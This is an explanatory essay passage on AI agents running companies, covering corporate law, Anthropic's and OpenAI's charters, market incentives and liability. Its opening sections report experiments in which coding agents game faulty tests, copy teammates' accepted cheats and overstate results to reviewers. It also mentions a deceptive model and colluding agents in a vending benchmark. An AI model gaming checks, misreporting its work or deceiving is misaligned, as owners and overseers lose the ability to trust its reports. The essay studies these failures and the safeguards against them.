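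About 16,000 of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model unrelated to the shop manager of the same name. When working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could see each other's earlier submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

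In teams, 33% of the agents cheated even before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated. The sentence was true and didn't cancel the rule against cheating, but many agents behaved as if it did.

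Catching the cheats only partly prevented other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. These results suggest that agents took the accepted label as a sign that cheating was allowed, and learned how to cheat from their teammate's code, which they could still see after a rejection.

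Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, but 82% did once the system had accepted it. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat with no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. After four rounds, 30% of the agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, where agents continued the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again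 on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid points out that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats from teammates, so Claude models in general don't necessarily resist bad examples.

The experiments used an unusual task that no agent could complete honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Real managers usually have an honest way to succeed, but a company whose AI managers share their results could easily reproduce these conditions. For example, head office might run a thousand factories, tell their AI managers not to pollute, and post each factory's profit, adding "target met" if it reaches 150. The clean plan can't reach 150. If the managers behaved like Vaid's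 agents, about 40 factories would dump their waste when the list showed only clean factories, causing total damage of 2,400. Once the list showed a polluting factory that had met its target, about 940 would dump their waste, causing total damage of 56,400. Factory managers may well behave differently from programmers, but head office could avoid the risk by checking the river before it posted "target met".

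Cheating can also deceive owners about whether the work was done at all. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes long tasks in which agents that cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better to AI reviewers. The reviewers caught much more of the cheating when told to look for it.

### Whether markets would correct this

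An agent that cheats instead of working wastes its owner's money, so one might expect markets to discourage cheating. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models how far they would. In the model, agents divide their effort between earning profit and raising a score that is worthless to the owner, and falling wages draw some of that effort back to useful work.

In the mathematical version, an agent has computing capacity A. It uses a for useful work and diverts b to the score, so a + b = A. It chooses b to maximize

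mΠ(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀),

where Π(a) is the company's profit, m is the fraction of profit that the agent expects people to keep after any disaster, ψ measures how much it cares about the score, and b₀ sets how quickly it tires of a higher score. The agent diverts computing until the next unit is worth the same in both uses, which means that m times the extra profit equals ψ/(b₀ + b).

The discipline can break down through the fraction m. Diversion raises the risk of a shared disaster, such as an attack that spreads through many companies' systems, and agents that expect such a disaster have less reason to do useful work.

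This can make expectations self-fulfilling. In the earlier example, where each unit of useful work adds 6 to profit and an agent values diverting the next unit at 12/(1 + b), each agent diverts 1 unit if it expects no disaster. Suppose diverting 1 unit each is too little to cause a disaster, but if every agent diverted 5 units, there would be a two-in-three chance of losing all profit. If agents expect that, each unit of useful work adds only 2 to expected profit, so each agent diverts 5 units. Either expectation comes true if all the agents share it, and they don't need to coordinate.

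Pinter gives an example in which agents could settle at either of two such outcomes. The table shows results for each, calculated from the example's numbers, where the maximum output is 1.

| | Little diversion | Much diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing diverted to the score | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Output before any disaster | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Fraction of output people can expect to keep | 86% | 2% |

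A third outcome, with 35% diverted, is unstable. If agents expected slightly more diversion than that, they would divert even more, until they reached 87%.

Pinter chose these numbers to show what is possible. The estimates Pinter obtained from AI models imply a single outcome with little diversion, although their pessimistic scenarios lead to much larger losses. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in real companies, so Pinter's model is more useful for explaining how market discipline could fail than for predicting whether it will.

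### Why owners may buy too much AI

Pinter also finds that owners may invest too much in AI, even when each correctly predicts how much their own agent will divert. Each owner treats wages and the risk of disaster as given. But if all companies expand their AI together, competition for workers raises wages. Useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner expected. The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which harms everyone and gives agents another reason to divert.

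In one example, the market outcome is 1 unit of AI capacity, but people would be best off with about 0.86. At 1 unit, a little more capacity brings society a benefit of 0.141 for every 0.200 it costs. As in the factory's decision about the river, each company gets the profit from its own AI but shares the risk with everyone else.

The result can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose people want software and electronic devices together, and agents in the software industry divert much more of their capacity than those in the device industry. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Software agents then shift capacity back to useful work, and total diversion can fall. When it does, device makers are investing too little in AI, because they don't count the benefit to everyone else. In Pinter's example, a small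 tax on AI makes people better off if it falls on one industry and worse off if it falls on the other. A government would therefore need to know a good deal about both industries before taxing either.

Owners can also pay to check their agents' work. But if every company checks more, agents do more useful work, wages rise and diversion becomes a little more attractive again, so part of the benefit disappears. Pinter finds that moving some spending from new AI to checking can make people better off if companies do it together.

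The amount of effort diverted may also change if one AI system controls many companies, as copies of a single manager might. Such a system would take into account that diverting effort lowers the wages its companies pay, but also that a disaster would hurt those companies. The first effect is a reason to divert more and the second a reason to divert less, and either could be larger.

The pressure that Pinter describes would not stop the vending machine cartels, because they raised profits. Competition sometimes stopped them, when one agent broke the agreement to win more customers. Suppliers and customers the agents had lied to might also have gone elsewhere, but an agent that maximizes only this year's balance would give little weight to losing them.

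Markets could even reward dishonest agents. An owner choosing a manager by its results in Vending-Bench would have picked the deceptive Opus 4.6 over the honest Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also made mistakes unrelated to its refusal to lie. It paid fraudulent suppliers roughly thirty times as much as the model before it did, and it often left its machine nearly empty, so its lower earnings don't prove that honesty reduces profit. But an owner who saw only the final balance couldn't tell whether honesty or these mistakes had lowered it, and would replace the honest manager anyway. By always choosing the model that earned the most, owners could cause amoral drift themselves, without a hostile bidder.

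### What a different objective would change

Telling an AI manager to maximize shareholder welfare could prevent harm that comes from faithfully pursuing profit. If the bank's owners would give up some profit to avoid exploiting poor borrowers, the consultancy needed to know that. But the experiments with teams suggest that a general statement of the owners' values may never reach the agent that makes the decision.

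A charge for damage would be easier to pass on to other agents. If the factory's owners applied their charge of 0.9 to every agent, not only the manager, the agent looking for the cheapest way to get rid of the waste would compare a saving of 50 with a charge of 54 and recommend the clean plan. It could do this without understanding the owners' values or reading emails about fish.

Owners who care only about money would welcome the cartel's higher prices, but a manager maximizing stakeholder welfare would not, because that manager would give customers equal weight.

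None of these objectives helps if the agent doesn't pursue it. An agent that writes code to pass a faulty test would do so whether its owners wanted market value or a clean river. This kind of cheating may be a bigger problem for broader objectives, because owners can check a claim about profit against a bank statement but may have only the agent's report on the state of the river. If the agent understated the damage, its owners would believe they had taken the fishermen into account, even though the river was as dirty as if they had asked for profit.

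Vaid recommends that a system accept work only if the work passes tests that the agents can't see. For the factory, that could mean paying somebody else to sample the water on days the AI manager doesn't know about. Owners who want only profit need a similar check on the accounts, and owners who also care about the river have to pay for both checks.

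## What the law permits and what a charter can secure

Owners who have chosen a goal for an AI manager still need to know whether the law permits it and whether a later board or buyer could undo it. In the United States, both answers depend mostly on Delaware law, because so many large companies incorporate there.

### What directors owe shareholders

Directors have fiduciary duties to act carefully and loyally for the company and its shareholders. The most famous American case on what these duties mean is *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends so that Ford Motor Company could expand and sell its cars more cheaply, and the Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the shares, sued. Michigan's highest court held that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends. But the court let Ford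 build a new factory, because judges are not business experts.

A Delaware court took a similar view in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist charged for very few of the classified ads on its website. Its two main owners wanted to preserve this culture even after their deaths, so they adopted a poison pill that limited who could buy eBay's 28% stake. The court cancelled the pill. It held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't defend a policy that openly aims not to maximize the company's value for its shareholders.

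That decision is awkward for supporters of shareholder welfare. The two men owned most of the shares, and they cared more about serving the site's users than about making money. The court protected the minority's financial interest against the majority's nonfinancial wishes, though it didn't order Craigslist to charge for more ads.

In practice, directors have much more freedom than these cases suggest. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois court refused to make the Chicago Cubs install lights for night baseball, although a shareholder complained that the team was losing money. The club's president was said to worry about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood, and the court thought the neighbourhood's condition might affect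 the business in the long run.

The factory's board could defend the clean plan in the same way, by saying that pollution might bring lawsuits or drive away customers. A court would probably accept this even if the directors' main motive was sympathy for the fishermen. The directors would be at legal risk if they admitted they were giving up 50 for other people's sake and expected nothing in return.

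An AI manager's instructions could amount to such an admission. A human manager who gives up profit for moral reasons leaves little evidence, but an instruction to subtract 90% of any damage from profit is a written policy of giving up money for outsiders. The board could call the 90% an allowance for legal and reputational risk, but that would be hard to believe if its own lawyers expected the company to pay for only a tenth of the damage. Writing shareholder welfare into an AI's objective is therefore risky for an ordinary company with dissenting shareholders.

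The business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who knowingly break the law for profit. If dumping the waste is illegal, they can't defend it by showing that the extra 50 is more than the likely fine.

The rule also gives directors less protection when they sell control of the company for cash. Since the *Revlon* case in 1986, Delaware has required them to seek the best price they reasonably can. A board that doesn't want to sell can usually refuse, but it has to argue that the company is worth more than the offer or that the bid threatens the company in some other way, not just that it would prefer a kinder owner.

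In Britain, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders while having regard to employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. The fishermen would belong on that list, but they couldn't sue to enforce the duty. Shareholders can try, with little hope of success. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental group with 27 Shell shares, pursue a claim against Shell's directors over climate change. Section 172 also lets a company adopt purposes other than its shareholders' benefit, and its directors must then pursue those purposes.

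### How much a board can hand to an AI

Delaware law requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, so an AI can't be one. A Hong Kong investment firm announced in 2014 that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board, but Hong Kong law didn't recognize it as a director either.

A board can still delegate a great deal. Delaware law requires a company's business to be run "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors don't have to set prices or hire staff themselves. They must make certain decisions, such as approving a merger or declaring a dividend, and they must remain able to overrule whoever runs the business. An AI could prepare and recommend a merger, but directors who approved it without trying to understand it would breach their duty of care. Ahern argues that the decision to adopt AI also belongs to the board, as part of its responsibility for strategy.

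An AI manager owes no fiduciary duties, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. A human executive who hid illegal dumping could be dismissed, sued and perhaps imprisoned. If an AI hid the dumping, shareholders could sue only the people involved, and would usually have to show that the directors failed to supervise.

Claims that directors failed to oversee a company are hard to win. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors are liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring serious risks, or if they ignore its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a case proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. A board that let an AI run a chemical factory and received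 reports only on profit would be in a similar position. One that paid for independent water tests and read the results would probably be safe, even if the AI sometimes deceived it.

### Public benefit corporations

Since 2013, Delaware has also let companies organize as public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. A public benefit corporation's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the corporation materially affects, and the public purpose.

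This removes the difficulty in *eBay v. Newmark*. The factory could name clean water as its purpose, and the board could openly tell its AI manager to subtract 90% of the damage. But the directors could also choose the dirty plan, because the law lets informed directors with no conflict of interest strike any balance that a person of sound judgment might, and 150 against 60 of damage would probably qualify.

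The fishermen can't challenge that choice. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, reports very little public litigation over how directors treat a company's purpose. It also cites scholars who consider the form nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects most directors who want to help outsiders.

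That criticism goes a little too far, because the public benefit corporation form helps in two cases where the ordinary rule fails, when the company is being sold and when somebody has written down its objective. But the form only allows directors to protect the river and doesn't require them to. It doesn't require them to ask what shareholders want either, so it isn't a rule of shareholder welfare. The permission can also be lost, because since 2020 a simple majority of the voting power has been enough to turn a public benefit corporation back into an ordinary one, unless its charter requires a larger vote.

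Few listed companies have tried the public benefit corporation form. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, Ortutay (2026) names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic.

### Who controls Anthropic

The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI expected commercial pressure and tried to design charters that would withstand it. This makes the two companies useful examples here, even though they are run by people.

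In its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. To protect this purpose, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees, one of them held by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity and don't share in its profits. The trust owns one special share that lets it choose directors but can never earn money.

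According to the filing, the trust elects a majority of the board, but Ortutay explains that the trust has limited power over one of those seats.

| Directors | Who chooses them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | The trust |
| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | The same shareholders |
| One | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | The trust, with the same consent |

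Anthropic expects its founders to control the nominating committee. If the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three, someone both sides had accepted would cast the deciding vote.

The founders' 50.1% comes from another single share, which also earns no money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing new stock can't dilute this voting power. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The voting power lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would run the company only after enough founders had left.

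This arrangement separates control from money. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Under Hart and Zingales's later voting rule, a smaller financial stake should make it easier for them to put the public first. Someone who owned 1.4% of the factory, about one founder's fraction of Anthropic, would vote for the clean plan if their λ (the weight they give to other people's losses) were above about 0.07. If they gave away 80% of those shares, the threshold would fall to about 0.01. The effect would be weaker if the shares went to charities whose wealth they also cared about. With little money at stake, the founders would also lose less money by pursuing a mistaken idea of the public good, and other shareholders couldn't stop them.

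The trust itself is hard to hold to its purpose. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held 10% of the relevant voting shares for at least a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The company, the trustees and the founders' group can also enforce it. According to the Harvard chapter, shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the company, but presumably not trustees who allowed something unsafe and profitable.

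### What Anthropic's critics doubt

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. At that price, 2% of the company would cost about $35 billion, so most investors could sue over its purpose only through the $2 million alternative.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the test would come when serving the public became costly. That purpose is much harder to measure than profit, and Kreps doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley will ask the right questions about it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, noted that the trust can't make everyday decisions. If it objects to a decision, it has to remove directors, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

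Anthropic has set aside about 5% of its stock for a public benefit fund. This is generous, but Friedman thought shareholders could do this kind of good themselves. A decision to delay a dangerous model is a better test, because nobody can undo a release by donating the profits. Under Anthropic's safety policy, as Sharma describes it, the chief executive and another officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' AI creates the risk anyway. Hart and Zingales considered the same argument but did not settle whether it is acceptable to do harm that a rival would otherwise do.

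The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers cited, among other things, Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, so the statement doesn't represent one view of what Anthropic should have done. The dropped commitment does show a limit of charters, because Anthropic could abandon a specific promise without changing the broad purpose in its charter.

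Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic thinks slowing the most advanced AI would work only if the whole industry did it. That may be true, and a company could hold this view in good faith. If it is true, a single company's charter can't secure the slowdown, however well it is drafted.

### How OpenAI's mission survived its restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. It later created for-profit subsidiaries to raise money and capped some investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole group and owed its duties to the mission.

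In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had full formal authority to do. Large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change in return for several commitments. One requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

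That commitment is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, because profit has no weight in those decisions. If the factory's board had to follow such a rule for the river, it would choose the clean plan whether the dirty one earned 150 or 1,500. Public officials can also enforce OpenAI's commitment, while enforcement of Anthropic's trust depends on its own trustees, the company, the founders and very large shareholders. But officials can also agree to change OpenAI's commitment. An expert told Fortune (2026) in June that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

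### Whether these charters resist amoral drift

Public benefit corporations are meant to resist the kind of pressure Twitter's directors faced in 2022, when they sold the company to Elon Musk after he offered $54.20 a share, well above the market price. Gadinis argues that even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have violated their duties to shareholders. That may be too strong, since a Delaware board can reject a high bid if it honestly believes the company is worth more. But Twitter's directors would have needed a financial reason. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have openly considered the site's users.

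Anthropic has a stronger defence, because a bidder who bought every share on the market would have only 49.9% of the votes. The takeover in Hart and Zingales's model therefore can't succeed without the founders. Founder control doesn't seem to deter investors. Lichtenberg cites data showing that since 1980, technology companies with unequal voting shares have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, though this may be because successful founders are better placed to demand such shares.

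*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies protected themselves against the wrong people. Their charters weaken ordinary shareholders, but the pressure at OpenAI came from "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for employees and suppliers who own part of the company and are hard to replace. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so many employees stood to lose a lot if the company collapsed. The chapter describes this explanation as speculative. Employees may also have trusted Altman or thought that the board had handled his dismissal badly.

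The argument applies to Anthropic too. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, but they can still have influence as suppliers of computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. The company expects its revenue to rise far above that rate, but it needs the growth to pay for the commitments, and a long pause would be very expensive whoever controlled the board.

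Some of the chapter's remedies are meant to make drift costly. One is a bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it keeps its social promises. Suppose the factory borrows 60 and must repay it only if it pollutes the river. With the clean plan, it keeps the 60 and earns 100, for a total of 160. With the dirty plan, it earns 150 but has to return the 60. Even owners who care only about money will choose the clean plan. But the bond needs lenders who would rather lose the 60 than see the river polluted, and according to the chapter, there are too few such lenders to pay for advanced AI.

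There is better evidence for owners who can't sell. The chapter cites research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen on companies owned by charitable foundations, mostly in Europe. These companies have been fairly profitable, and they do well when the foundation's directors keep some distance from management but still feel like owners. The chapter doubts that Anthropic's trustees will feel like owners, because they serve one-year terms.

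An AI-run company's managers would own no shares and couldn't threaten to join a rival, so the company wouldn't face the kind of pressure that OpenAI's employees applied. But it might depend entirely on one developer for its management and on one cloud company for its computing, and if either cut it off, the business would stop that day.

An AI-run company's charter could also be more exact. Nobody can write a human manager's conscience into a charter, but the owners of the factory could require the AI's instructions to include a charge of at least 90% of any damage, and let only a two-thirds vote reduce that charge. A new board then couldn't change the objective with one sentence. The clause would still depend on independent tests of the AI and independent estimates of the damage, and it would lock in any mistake the founders made.

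### Companies with no human owner

All these charters assume that somebody owns the company. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law may already allow a company with no owners. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members, with a founding agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. The person then resigns as its only member. Some states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argued that the agreement could override this. Two such companies might also become each other's only member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept these readings of the law, which go far beyond what lawmakers intended.

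An ownerless company has no shareholders, so it can't serve their welfare or make them richer by raising its market value. If it earned the extra 50 from the dirty plan and spent the money only on more computing for itself, nobody would benefit, and the fishermen would still lose 60. Such a company could have a charitable purpose instead, but someone would have to check that it followed that purpose, and with no members, nobody inside the company would have a reason to sue if it didn't.

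The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki accepted in 2018 that software could control a company in this way, but considered it dangerous. LoPucki thought such companies would do best in crime and other antisocial business, because they have no human controllers for the police to arrest. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones were run by software. A state ban might achieve little, because a company can re-register in another state that wants the fees.

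Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AIs would run but identified humans would have to own. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Its owner would give a digital key to an AI manager, which could issue more limited permissions to other agents. At the factory, the agent in charge of waste might be allowed to hire licensed disposal firms but not to open the valve to the river. The law would treat anything done with the A-corp's credentials as its own act, so the company couldn't blame a rogue agent.

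The proposal's main aim is to make AI agents respond to the law. Arbel and colleagues reason that an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If an A-corp holds these resources and a court can take them away, an AI manager has a reason to avoid causing harm, whether or not it cares about harm. It also has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste the money or expose the A-corp to lawsuits. A-corps that choose their agents badly will run out of resources and disappear. Over time, the surviving A-corps should each behave like a single agent with stable goals.

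A-corps might become predictable for this reason and still not serve their owners. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its senior AI managers, which may differ from the owners' goals. Selection doesn't favor protecting the river either. An A-corp that earns 150 can buy more computing than one that earns 100, so the dirty factories will outgrow the clean ones unless courts make the dirty ones pay for at least five-sixths of the damage.

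### What liability and insurance could do

Arbel and colleagues would give the owners of A-corps limited liability, so that, like shareholders in ordinary companies, they could usually lose only what they invested. This would encourage people to set up A-corps, but it would also weaken the threat of a lawsuit. Suppose the factory dumps its waste, earns 150 and pays out all but 20 to its owners before the fishermen win their case. The fishermen collect 20 instead of 60, and the owners keep 130. Courts can sometimes recover money that a company moved to escape a debt, or make the owners pay, but the fishermen would have to sue again. Arbel and colleagues would consider expanding the owners' liability if experience showed a need for it.

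Lawmakers could instead require every A-corp to carry insurance for at least 60 of damage. The fishermen would then receive their money even if the company had none left. Whether the river stayed clean would depend on the premium. If the insurer could see what the factory did, and charged 60 for dumping and nothing for the clean plan, the dirty plan would earn 90 and the clean plan 100, so the AI would choose the clean one. If the insurer couldn't tell the difference and charged every factory 30, the dirty plan would earn 120 and the clean plan 70. Insurers would therefore have reason to demand water samples, the AI's records and the right to test the AI before setting a price.

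The same requirement could make ownerless companies less dangerous. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that nobody could switch off, and banks and landlords could refuse to deal with an uninsured one. But a company engaged in crime would try to avoid insurers, banks and landlords, and insurance does nothing about damage that nobody traces to its source.

Some harms would also be too large for any company or insurer to pay. The Harvard chapter quotes the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in 2023. He observes that for catastrophic risks, such as nuclear proliferation, the legal system usually abandons ordinary controls for extraordinary ones. He thinks good corporate governance can help for a while, but that governments will have to take responsibility for AI safety. In Frazier (2026), *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company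 Pressure*, he was still discussing what could make a company's commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit.
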